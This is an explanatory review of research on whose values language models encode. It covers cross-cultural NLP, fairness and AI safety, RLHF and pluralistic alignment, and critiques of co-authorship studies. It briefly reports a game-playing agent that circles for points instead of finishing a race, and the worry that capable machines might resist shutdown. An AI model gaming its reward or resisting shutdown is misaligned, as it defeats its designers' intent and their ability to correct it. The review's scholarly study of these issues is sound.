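# Whose values do language models encode? How research in NLP, fairness and AI safety developed with little exchange

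## Three research communities that ask whose values models encode

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Developers usually train it further on people's judgments about which answers are good. Both stages affect how bluntly the model refuses a request, which jokes it treats as offensive, and whether it puts family before work. Researchers call these patterns the values a model encodes, without implying that the model holds convictions. People disagree about most such matters, so one group's judgments can end up in a system that many others use.

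Three research communities have studied whose values language models encode. Researchers in cross-cultural natural language processing came to the question from work on many languages, those in fairness from studying discrimination by automated systems, and those in AI safety from studying how hard it is to control capable machines.

### The communities and their borders

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Cross-cultural NLP starts from the concern that a multilingual system may handle a language well but serve its speakers badly. Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues (2022) gave this work a framework in *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP*. They argue that the boundaries of languages and cultures don't always match, since English speakers share no single worldview, while the Nordic countries have a fairly uniform culture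 but several languages. They list four ways in which cultures differ that matter to language technology: linguistic form and style, shared background knowledge, the topics people care to discuss, and values. Beer reviews, a stock dataset for sentiment detection, mean little in a culture that drinks no beer and may offend people where religion forbids alcohol.

Researchers in this community typically compare a multilingual model with what people in some country believe. An early example is *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2022). The researchers took questions from two international values surveys, rewrote each as a sentence with a gap, and translated the sentences into 13 languages, each standing for one country. Then they measured which word three multilingual models rated more likely to fill the gap, for instance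 whether time for home life is "important" or "unimportant". The models' answers varied by language, but the variation only weakly matched the differences between countries in the surveys. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that letting one language stand for one country is crude.

Fairness research begins with harm to social groups. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) lists some of its formative cases: facial analysis software that worked poorly for women and non-white people, racially biased parole recommendations, and language programs that tied occupations to gender. Researchers in this tradition typically study a dataset or a system already in use, and the people it affects. The landmark paper on language technology is a critique, *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020), which reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in NLP and found that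 they often did not specify which behaviour was harmful, to whom, and why. It sorted the papers by two types of harm. A system does allocational harm when it distributes jobs or credit unfairly, and representational harm when it demeans a group or fails to recognise that the group exists. Thirty of the papers gave allocational harms as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them.

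Other fairness researchers focused on the people who label datasets. *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) and *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) both concern these annotators' individual and collective identities.

AI safety is about getting capable machines to do what people want. Gabriel and Ghazavi trace the worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that before we start a machine we cannot interrupt, we had better be sure its purpose is the one we really desire. The field usually studies an agent with an objective. In one well-known case, researchers trained a program to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, and it circled endlessly to collect points and never finished the race. Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell extended the concern to machines far more capable than people, which might resist being switched off because a machine that is off cannot reach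 its goal. Gabriel and Ghazavi observe that most of this literature pictured one person instructing one machine. This leaves out disagreement between people, though the simplification is understandable when nobody yet knows how to make the machine follow anyone.

This tradition entered commercial language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people preferred. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF at OpenAI to produce InstructGPT, which followed requests much better than its predecessor, GPT-3.

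These communities are research traditions more than groups with fixed members, and many authors belong to two or three. Blodgett and colleagues began their search in the archive of the main NLP association, so much of the fairness research on language is NLP research. Hershcovich and colleagues discuss bias research at length and find their own field in an "impossible position" because it should respect each culture's values, but some of those values hurt members of that culture. Ouyang and colleagues cite Blodgett and colleagues. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, a doctoral dissertation from an NLP group, names two inspirations: Lora Aroyo, who has written on disagreement among raters since 2013, and Iason Gabriel of DeepMind.

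Separation also occurs within a single community. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) identified at least three groups within NLP that worked on rater disagreement with little or no overlap. Two papers that don't cite each other are therefore weak evidence of a divide between communities, since this also happens within one field.

### Two senses of value pluralism

Philosophers use "value pluralism" for the view that there are several basic values which cannot be reduced to one. AI researchers usually mean that people and groups hold different values. Either can be true without the other. Someone torn between telling a dying friend the truth and sparing him pain faces a conflict between values without disagreeing with anyone. If half the residents of a town care only about happiness and the other half only about obeying God, they disagree about values, but none of them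 is a pluralist in the philosophers' sense.

Both senses have technical counterparts. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for "pluralistic alignment", calls a benchmark monistic if it scores a model on a single objective and pluralistic if it keeps separate scores for several. To combine those scores into one number, a developer needs a rule for trading objectives against each other. Even if every rater agreed about every answer, a philosophical pluralist would have reason to doubt that any such rule is the right one.

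*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) addresses the sense of the question that concerns different people. Gabriel divides alignment into a technical part (how to build values into a machine) and a normative part (which values to build in), and he doubts that engineers can finish the technical part and add the values afterwards. Reinforcement learning, for example, maximises a numerical reward, which suits moral theories that maximise some good. It is much less clear how to make such a system respect rights, which are not supposed to be added up and traded away.

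His central claim is that designers should not try to find the true morality and program it. The argument starts from the political philosopher John Rawls. Reasonable people hold contrasting beliefs about value, and evidence and argument alone will not bring them together. So even a designer who had found the moral truth could not convince everyone of it, and by building it into a powerful technology would impose it on those who disagreed. What designers need are principles that people can accept as fair while continuing to disagree. Gabriel considers several ways to find them:

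- **Overlapping consensus.** People endorse the same principles for their own different reasons. Human rights are the obvious candidate. But the rights with the widest support are mostly protections against harm, which say little about what an AI system should prioritise, and rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support.
- **A veil of ignorance.** People choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel expects them to pick safety, somewhat more tentatively human control, and perhaps a rule that favours the worst off.
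- **Social choice.** People's views are combined by a formula, or people deliberate and vote. Impossibility theorems limit what any formula can achieve, and voting raises its own questions about who takes part.

Gabriel takes from political theory the premise that people are free and equal. Some moral outlooks don't accept that premise, so the search for fair principles isn't neutral even at the start. But the premise imposes much less than a complete moral doctrine would, and it is hard to see how any procedure could do without one like it.

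### From judgments to labels and rewards

In practice, developers face disagreement when they label data, well before anyone turns to philosophers such as Rawls. Suppose a company wants a program that detects toxic comments. It writes guidelines and has five people, called raters, label each comment. Three raters call one comment toxic and two do not. A majority vote turns this into the single label "toxic", known as the gold label. The company trains the program to reproduce gold labels and then grades it by how often it does. A comment that all five raters found toxic gets the same label, so the program cannot learn from the training data which of the two was contested. Some developers replace the vote with a statistical estimate that gives certain raters more weight, but the result is usually still one label.

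Plank thinks a gold label makes sense for "Does this image contain a bird?" but often doesn't for "Is this comment toxic?". She distinguishes error, such as a lapse of attention, from human label variation, where the item is ambiguous or people see it differently. The best argument for choosing labels by vote is that some dissenting labels are errors, and Plank grants that telling errors from real variation is an open challenge. Developers who don't want to vote can discard items with low agreement, which leaves them less data, or train on the individual labels, with or without the gold label.

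*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and describes the majority vote as still standard practice. It also reports a shift towards labels that a model proposes and a person only checks. People tend to accept a plausible suggestion, so some disagreement disappears before any vote.

RLHF has no gold label, but it faces the same decision. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the method into three steps, and InstructGPT shows what each involves:

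1. Train a model to follow instructions. OpenAI's contractors, about 40 people, wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. Collect comparisons and train a reward model. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Every ranking breaks down into pairs (four answers make six pairs), and from these a second model learned to give any answer a score.
3. Optimise. The first model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the first model towards whatever scores higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

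The scores usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If 70 of 100 raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap would be the same if all 100 raters were unsure and each picked A seven times out of ten. Because the reward model gives each answer only one score, it represents a divided population and a hesitant one identically, and the training in the third step favours A in either case.

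InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one person judge most comparisons, so nobody could know whether a second rater would have chosen differently. A labelling project with five raters per comment records their disagreement before taking a majority vote.

Ouyang and colleagues openly name the groups that shaped their model, under the heading "Who are we aligning to?" The contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a chat room, and OpenAI's customers supplied the prompts that made up most of the training material. They doubt that a model should always follow the average rater's preferences, and suggest that when a text disproportionately affects a minority, the preferences of raters from that minority might get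 more weight.

According to Lambert, RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The right answer to an arithmetic problem doesn't depend on who grades it, but preferences that are hard to write down still enter training through human comparisons and related methods.

### Three ways for a model to be pluralistic

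A developer who doesn't want to average out differences in people's values has to decide what the model should do instead. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three possibilities, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) applies all three to the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. In a hypothetical city, 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions, and 20% want to keep things as they are.

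Under **Overton pluralism**, the model presents the whole range of reasonable views, so its reply sets out all three positions. The name comes from the "Overton window", political science's term for the ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Somebody has to decide which views the window includes. If it is too wide, the model makes fringe claims seem more respectable than they are.

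Under **steerable pluralism**, the model adopts a view that someone specifies. If asked to put access for people with limited mobility first, it reasons about the streets from that priority. The model succeeds if it stays faithful to the specified view. When asked to represent a group of people instead of a principle, a model may produce a stereotype that people outside the group can mistake for the group's actual views.

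Under **distributional pluralism**, a model should give each answer about as often as a chosen population G does. Asked the question many times, it should favour broad expansion in about half its answers, exemptions in 30% and the status quo in 20%. Formally, for a question x and every answer y, the model's probability P_M(y | x) should be close to P_G(y | x), the share of G that gives this answer. Researchers want this property when they simulate an opinion poll, but it would be strange in an adviser, because each user would get one view at random and the model would express harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

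A model can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. A reply that covers all three positions doesn't show how popular each one is. A model can also match the population overall while misjudging the groups within it. In a constructed example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size favour an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a model gets them backwards. Its overall answers split evenly, as the population's do, but its estimate for each group is off by 0.6. For the same reason, they distinguish pluralistic alignment from cultural alignment, which is the degree to which a model's answers match those of a country or culture. A model can reproduce a country's dominant norm and fail to represent the people there who reject it.

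### Four labels for similar results

When two communities publish similar results, one may have learned from the other, one may have unknowingly repeated the other's work, or the results may be only superficially similar. Four labels distinguish these cases, and each requires different evidence.

| Label | Dates | Claim | Citation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rediscovery | One result is clearly earlier | Substantially the same | The later work does not cite the earlier one |
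| Acknowledged borrowing | One result is clearly earlier | The same, or built on it | The later work credits the earlier one for the claim |
| Independent parallel | Close together, about a year or less | Substantially the same | Neither draws on the other |
| Mere resemblance | Any | Different once spelled out | Does not settle the matter |

The first step in comparing papers is to check whether they make the same claim, because they can use the same words to mean different things. Two 2022 papers both describe language models as misaligned. Arora and colleagues mean that differences between a model's answers in different languages don't match the differences found in surveys of the corresponding countries. Ouyang and colleagues mean that predicting the next word is a different goal from following a user's instructions. These are different claims, and neither result would be evidence for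 the other.

Sometimes there is evidence that researchers reached the same idea independently. Plank urges researchers to publish each rater's labels along with the gold label, and she credits two groups who had "independently raised" the point in 2021. She acknowledges borrowing it from them. Sorensen and colleagues also acknowledge a source when they object that RLHF treats human variation as noise instead of signal. They cite work by Aroyo and colleagues on rater disagreement, so in this case the idea passed from one community to another.

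Rediscovery is the hardest label to establish because it requires showing that an author did not get the idea from earlier work. The author may have heard the idea in conversation or read it in a third paper that didn't credit the source, and the reference list would not show either route. Publication dates can also mislead, because a paper may circulate for months before a conference publishes it, so the comparison should use the earliest public version of each paper. Even when a paper cites an earlier one, it may do so only for the dataset, without crediting the argument.

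## Who writes papers with whom

People who write a paper together have usually talked about it, so co-authorship can point to contact that reference lists miss. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used co-authorship to measure the distance between AI safety and AI ethics, by which they mean roughly the fairness community plus work on privacy, misinformation and regulation. The paper appeared online in December 2025 and in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI in July 2026.

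They conclude that the two fields are in "schism", with more than 80% of collaborations staying within one field or the other. Their data support a separation, but a weaker and less certain one than they describe.

### How the study sorted papers and people

The study covers 12 conference venues from 2020 to 2025: four in machine learning (ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and AAAI), five in NLP (ACL, NAACL, EMNLP, EACL and the Findings series), and three in ethics or safety (AIES, FAccT and SaTML). Together they published 102,329 papers, not counting the 2025 volumes of NeurIPS and ICML, which weren't out yet. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, partly to avoid counting papers twice. This also excluded company reports and some influential work that was never published at a conference.

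Two filters cut the collection to 6,442 papers. The first was a list of 114 safety keywords (such as "reward hacking", "jailbreaking" and "human feedback") and 102 ethics keywords (such as "algorithmic bias", "hate speech" and "informed consent"). A paper that matched any of them went through. On 225 hand-labelled papers, this caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but with false-positive rates of 41% and 56%. So a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then read the title and abstract of each remaining paper and decided whether its main topic was AI safety or AI ethics. Two people checked 120 of these decisions. They agreed with each other on 111, and with the model on 109 and 113. (The paper gives the first result as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, but 0.925 is just 111 divided by 120.)

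Roytburg and Miller then scored each paper by the share of its keywords that were safety keywords. They classed a paper as pure safety if it scored 1, pure ethics if it scored 0, and mixed if it scored anything in between. They scored each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers.

| | Number | Mixed | Pure safety | Pure ethics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | 6,442 | 9.5% | 44.6% | 45.9% |
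| All authors | 20,690 | 18.3% | 46.5% | 35.1% |
| Authors with two or more papers | 4,564 | 51.0% | 27.0% | 22.0% |

The author network contains only the people in the last row, and 51% of them are mixed, compared with about 9% of authors with a single paper. So most people who published on these topics more than once used the vocabulary of both fields, which is hard to reconcile with a schism.

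The keywords are arguably crude. The safety list contains "testing" and "validation", and the ethics list contains "transparency", so one stray word can cause a specialist to be labeled a mixed author. The same keywords produced every other label in the study, including the ones behind its headline result, so this problem could affect those too. The language model also assigned a category to each paper it let through, and those labels would probably have been better.

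"Safety" is also very broad here. It covers robustness to unfamiliar data, adversarial testing and formal verification, and SaTML is a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Many of these researchers may have little to do with the tradition of Wiener, Bostrom and Russell. Others define safety differently. In *The state of global AI safety research*, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research output, lists algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the notable clusters within AI safety. On that definition, much of the ethics side would belong to safety and a good part of the gap would disappear. In a later post, *Still a drop in the bucket*, ETO acknowledges that AI safety has no single authoritative definition. Its own broad definition takes in about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023.

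For the question of whose values models encode, the bigger limitation is that the study doesn't isolate work on values. Neither keyword list includes terms for culture or pluralism. The language model's instructions excluded dataset and survey papers unless they made a new contribution to ethics or safety, and much research on models' values consists of datasets and surveys. About a third of the 6,442 papers come from NLP venues, but cross-cultural NLP has no category of its own, so its papers are either counted as safety, ethics or mixed, or missing.

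### Homophily, shortest paths and null models

In a co-authorship network, each point is an author, and a link joins any two who have written a paper together. **Homophily** is the share of links that join members of the same group.

A **shortest path** is the smallest number of links between two people. For example, a person's Erdős number is their distance from the prolific mathematician Paul Erdős. These distances tend to be small. In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, the physicist Newman found that physicists who posted to a large preprint archive in the late 1990s were about six steps apart on average. Newman himself had 26 collaborators, who had 623 further collaborators, so a few more steps reach most of a field.

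On their own, such numbers say little. If 90% of the people in a network worked on safety, most links would join two safety researchers even if nobody cared what their co-authors worked on. The remedy is a **null model**, a randomised version of the network that shows what would appear by chance. Roytburg and Miller use two, and ran each 1,000 times:

- **Label shuffle.** The links stay where they are, and a computer deals out the safety and ethics labels at random. This gives the result to expect from a network of this shape if topic had no bearing on collaboration.
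- **Degree-preserving rewiring.** Authors keep the same number of collaborators, but the computer randomises who those collaborators are. This removes research groups and other clusters.

Controlling for the structure of a co-authorship network can change conclusions. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) used a permutation test to study collaboration among computer scientists and found that members of several racial groups tended to collaborate within their own group. But it didn't reproduce earlier findings that men favour male co-authors, possibly because the earlier studies didn't control properly for the network's structure.

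### Does most collaboration stay inside one field?

Roytburg and Miller report homophily of 83.1% among authors and 71.2% in a network of papers, where two papers are linked if they share an author. Both figures are significantly higher than in the null models (p < 0.01 for authors).

The study's separate figures for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%) imply that, of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 cross between the fields. Safety authors therefore account for about 55% of the link ends and ethics authors for 45%. If people chose co-authors without regard to field, about 51% of links (0.55² + 0.45²) would join authors in the same field, far below the observed 83%.

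But 47, 36 and 17 already add up to 100, so there is no separate share for links to mixed authors, who make up half the network. Either the study dropped those links or it assigned each mixed author to one side. The second seems more likely, because 17 in every 100 links cross between safety and ethics. By the study's own definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have a paper in common, since it would count towards both scores and make at least one of them mixed. The paper doesn't state what rule it used, though the published version links to the code and data, so someone could find out. In any case, it can't be right that four out of five collaborations are between "authors who are exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

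The author labels are also circular, because a co-written paper counts towards the scores of both people who wrote it. If two people have written two papers each, one of them together, half of each person's record is the same paper, so their scores will tend to be similar whatever else they work on. Shuffling the labels removes this similarity, so all of it is counted as a preference for one's own field in the comparison with the null model. A better test would label each author using only the papers they wrote without the co-author in question, though it's unclear how far the 83% would fall.

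The result for papers doesn't have this problem, since each paper gets its label from its own text. But an author with 20 papers creates 190 links, so prolific authors have a large influence on the result. It is probably still the better measure. The same arithmetic as before gives a chance level of about 52%, against the observed 71.2%, so authors tend to stick to one kind of paper. The separation is lopsided, though. Homophily among pure safety papers is only 46.5%, so more than half of their counted links lead to ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller explain the lower figure for papers by a small number of authors who publish on both sides. As support, they report that homophily among authors rose to 90.7% when they removed the 400 best-connected authors.

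### Distance between the fields

If most co-authorship links stay within safety or within ethics, it should take more steps to get from one field to the other. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author were connected by a path of at most five steps, compared with 21.5% in networks with shuffled labels (p < 0.001).

This is the clearest comparison with chance in the study, but the appendix complicates it. The share of pairs within reach was:

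| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At three co-authorship steps, an ethics author and a safety author are less likely to be connected than two authors in the same field. At five steps, an ethics author is more likely to reach a randomly chosen safety author than another ethics author. Part of the apparent distance between the fields therefore reflects the loose structure of ethics research, where many small groups work separately. By seven steps, the difference between cross-field pairs and the average for pairs within a field is no longer statistically significant. Researchers in the two fields seldom share close collaborators, but the gap between the fields is small at longer distances.

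The true distances are also shorter than those shown here, because the network contains only papers that passed the filters. If a safety researcher and an ethics researcher once wrote a paper together about machine translation, that paper does not link them in the network.

### Bridges that depend on a few people

Roytburg and Miller's other main claim is that contact between the fields is fragile. They took the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors and measured **bridge concentration**, the share of those paths that pass through the best-connected authors. The top 1% of authors, about 46 people, are on 58.0% of the paths, and the top 5% are on 88.1%.

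When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the top 1% still carry 52.9% of the paths and the top 5% carry 86.4%. A network of this shape would therefore send most paths through the same few people even if the labels meant nothing, and the division between safety and ethics adds about five percentage points at most. Rewired networks are less concentrated, at 38.3% and 77.0%, which suggests that the arrangement of research groups matters. But research groups exist in every field. In Newman's physics network, an average of 64% of a scientist's shortest paths to everyone else ran through a single collaborator.

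The test of fragility has a similar weakness. When Roytburg and Miller remove 100 of the best-connected authors, the share of paths through the top 1% falls to 0.0%, which they take as a sign that exchange between the fields is tenuous. But the share is also 0.0% in both null models, probably only because the people in the top 1% were among the 100 removed. They write that the decline "far outpaces" the decline in the null models, but when they remove 200 authors, the share of paths through the top 5% drops less in the real network (37 points) than in the shuffled networks (39) or the rewired ones (59).

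The abstract also mistakenly attributes more than 85% of bridging connections to "just 5% of papers". The matching result, 88.1%, is for the top 5% of authors. The difference matters to anyone acting on the finding, because 5% of the papers would be about 320 papers, while 5% of the authors in the network is about 230 people. Roytburg and Miller kept the sentence in the published version.

### A network of hand-picked safety papers

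Selecting papers by keyword includes authors whom many safety researchers wouldn't recognise as colleagues. A group of doctoral students in social science avoided this by choosing papers by hand. They began with landmark papers in AI safety, added others through social media, online forums and searches for prominent researchers, and checked the result against four expert reading lists. Their final set contained 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

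Over 95% of these authors are in one connected network. Universities are its most central institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but rank much lower in centrality because they collaborate less with outsiders. People with several affiliations make up under 10% of the authors but more than 60% of the top quarter when authors are ranked by how many of the network's shortest paths run through them. Many had moved between universities and companies in mid-career. The students conclude that AI safety is less a unified field than a "trading zone" between different kinds of institutions.

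These results depend heavily on the choice of papers. Papers that insiders regard as the canon are likely to come from people who know each other, so a connected network is unsurprising. When the students asked for comments, one reader estimated that the repositories of research fellowships and similar organisations alone would bring the total to 400 or 500 papers. Fellowships can also distort the affiliations, because their mentors come from universities and companies, and fellows may list the university where they are studying. The students plan to compare their results with a larger and less selective collection.

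The 200 papers include no ethics group, so they can't confirm or refute the gap between safety and ethics. They do offer a comparison within safety research that the larger study lacks. If links within safety research depend on a few people who move between universities and companies, then such dependence is normal in the field, and finding it between safety and ethics is weak evidence of a special barrier there.

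### Co-authorship and the flow of ideas

Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citation because it shows active collaboration, while a citation can mean many things. The choice is reasonable, but much contact between researchers never leads to a joint paper. Laudel interviewed scientists for *What do we measure by co-authorships?* and found that about half of their collaborations were invisible in formal publications and about a third led only to an acknowledgement. A fairness researcher who spends an afternoon explaining rater disagreement to a safety team, for example, will probably not be an author of its paper.

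Researchers are more likely to cite people close to them, but most citations still go to people outside their circle of co-authors. Wallace, Larivière and Gingras (2012), in *A Small World of Citations?*, studied eight specialties over more than 50 years and found little tendency to cite close collaborators, apart from self-citation. Kozlowski, Pradier and colleagues (2025), in *Citation proximus*, found a stronger effect among economists in the United States. In their model, a direct link between authors raised the probability of a citation by more than ten percentage points compared with a distance of six or more steps. Wallace and colleagues looked only two steps out, which may explain some of the difference. Even in the economics data, the typical distance between citing and cited authors was four steps, excluding self-citations, compared with six for papers in general.

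This makes co-authorship much better evidence of contact than of isolation. If an AI safety researcher has written with a fairness researcher and later repeats a result from fairness research without citing it, it is hard to believe that the result could not have reached them. But the lack of a joint paper is almost no evidence that it didn't. The InstructGPT paper cites Blodgett and colleagues, for example, but that citation would add no link to a co-authorship network. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge in their limitations that they measured social and institutional separation, not necessarily a lack of intellectual exchange, although their results section calls the "intellectual exchange" between the fields tenuous.

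## How each community defines values and culture

Co-authorship can show that researchers were in contact, but not whether they write about the same things. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the content of the two fields by analysing the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers on AI ethics and AI safety, first by computer and then by hand. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers who share venues without engaging with each other's ideas can end up "rediscovering" each other's concepts, but they didn't test whether this has happened.

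### Words that belong to one field

The 1,770 ethics papers are the full proceedings of two conferences, AIES and FAccT, since 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took 383 safety papers from an earlier review and collected the rest of the 1,780 from 35 labs and individual researchers. They left out blog posts, where safety researchers discuss a lot of new work, because these rarely have usable metadata.

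This makes the comparison uneven. A paper counted as ethics if it appeared at one of the two conferences, whatever its subject, while a safety paper had to come from certain people and pass a check of its topic. That check was apparently loose, because the safety papers include *Consistency Models*, in which OpenAI researchers present a faster way to generate images, and another on training image-recognition networks without labels. Some of the contrast between the collections is therefore between ethics and machine learning in general. Neither collection draws on the main NLP conferences, so cross-cultural NLP is mostly missing.

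Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identified distinctive words by giving each word a log-odds ratio. If a word's share of the text is p in ethics abstracts and q in safety abstracts, its score is roughly ln(p/q). A word four times as common in ethics abstracts scores about 1.4, or −1.4 if it is four times as common in safety abstracts. To keep rare words from dominating, they added a small count to every word, which also avoids division by zero, and divided each score by its uncertainty, so that a word with three occurrences doesn't outrank one with three hundred.

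Ethics abstracts use "fairness" and "bias", along with words that are rare in safety abstracts, such as "injustice", "intersectional", "participatory" and "recourse" (a way to challenge an automated decision). Safety abstracts use "reinforcement", "adversarial" and "robustness", and words like "catastrophic" and "backdoor" (a hidden trigger planted in a model) appear almost only there. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't discuss "values" or "culture" among their examples. Word counts would show little about how each field defines these terms, because two fields can use "values" equally often and mean different things.

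Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured how similar whole abstracts are. SentenceBERT turns each abstract into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar embeddings. The similarity of two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The average similarity between ethics and safety abstracts from the same year has risen over time. They then compared each year's abstracts with the average embedding of the other field, and found that safety had moved towards ethics more than the reverse.

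They caution that AI writing tools may be behind part of the recent convergence, since these tools make scientific prose more uniform. The tools can't explain any convergence before late 2022, when they came into wide use. A change of subject probably matters more. In 2018 a typical safety paper might have been about an agent in a simulated world and a typical ethics paper about risk scores in court, but many researchers in both fields now study language models. Two abstracts about language models will have similar embeddings even if their authors disagree completely about whose values a model should follow.

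### Value conflict in the hand-sorted abstracts

For the manual part, one of the two researchers read every title and abstract in random order and assigned each paper up to three categories from a list of risks (60 for ethics and 56 for safety) and from a similar list of remedies. That researcher did this twice, once using only the lists for the paper's own field and once using both fields' lists together.

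Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that the risk of failing to understand conflicts between plural values concerns almost only ethics. Even there it is a minority concern, with 95 entries in the category for neglecting "metaethics and pluralistic morality" and 26 in the one for "cross-cultural moral variance", compared with 843 for bias in automated decisions. The safety list has no equivalent. Its nearest category, with 145 entries, is the misidentification of goals and rewards, where a machine pursues something other than what its designers meant.

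Yet when they turn to remedies, they call the effort to understand and learn human values "perhaps the most striking overlap" between the fields. Both findings can be true, because a safety researcher can work on inferring what people want without asking what to do when people want different things. The methods also differ, since ethics researchers often involve the affected people in designing a system, which is almost absent from the safety papers.

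The "almost solely" is still doubtful, because it depends partly on how the papers were sorted. *Steerable Pluralism*, by Adams and colleagues (2025), is about aligning language models with different people's values, but it counts as ethics because it appeared at AIES. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, by Stastny and colleagues (2021), is in the safety collection. It is about conflicting norms, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite it as an example of "multi-agent goal resolution", a heading that mentions neither values nor pluralism. Only one person sorted the papers, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have chosen other categories.

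### Values as preferences

Abstracts rarely define "values", so finding out what researchers mean by the term requires reading whole papers. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, did this for 94 papers on value alignment. They began with four influential papers on learning from human feedback, including the InstructGPT paper, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They ranked these by citations and discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Two of five annotators, all co-authors, then answered 13 questions about each paper.

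| Finding | Share of papers | How often annotators agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No definition or description of values | 79% | 75% |
| Preferences stand in for values | 82% | 86% |
| No specific group whose values count | 91% | 80% or 87% (two versions of the item) |
| Values are measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Method maximises a utility or reward | 87% | 84% |
| Values don't change | 53% | 51% |
| "Thin" description of values | 66% | 53% |

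The last row uses the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's distinction between thin and thick description. "People in this village respect their parents" is a thin description. A thick description would include what respect requires there, when a son may refuse his father, and how the villagers themselves explain it. Only 3% of the papers had thick descriptions.

Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, but the items in their own table average about 70%. Annotators agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper treats value as one thing or many, so the study is weak evidence of how common pluralism is in either sense. The raw percentages also need to be compared with chance. If two people each answered "no definition" for a random 79% of papers, they would agree on about 67% of them (0.79² + 0.21²), which is not much below the observed 75%. For the 91% result, chance agreement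 would be about 84%, roughly the same as the observed agreement. The result on preferences is the most reliable of the three, with 86% agreement against about 69% expected by chance. The other two results could still be about right as totals, since annotators can agree on how many papers lack a definition while disagreeing about which ones.

Two figures reported by Smart and colleagues can't both be right. They report that 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of human raters, and also that 77% of the papers with human raters did not. If those 29 papers were the remaining 23%, there would be about 126 papers with human raters, which is more than 94.

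The sample is a bigger problem. All four starting papers train models on people's preferences, so it is unsurprising that the papers citing them do too. Smart and colleagues concede this for utility maximisation, which is built into RLHF, but the same reasoning applies to their result on preferences. If they had started from Gabriel's philosophical work, they would probably have found more principles and fewer preference scores. Ranking by citations also favours older papers, and the collection stops in 2024, the year Sorensen and colleagues proposed pluralistic alignment. The study therefore describes well-cited work in the RLHF tradition better than it describes AI safety today.

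Smart and colleagues also openly criticize the field. They call the idea that alignment can avert catastrophe "a contested belief" and accuse researchers of "erasing human inputs". Their critical view hardly affects whether a paper names a group of people, but it could well affect whether an annotator finds a description thin.

Their main argument is that anyone who trains a model on preferences is committed to a theory from economics in which values belong to individuals, stay fixed and reduce to a single quantity. This seems too strong as a claim about what researchers believe, since a teacher can mark essays out of ten without thinking that good writing has only one dimension. But a pupil who sees only the mark learns nothing about the separate qualities behind it, and a model trained on a single score is in the same position whatever its designers believe.

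### Other reviews of alignment research

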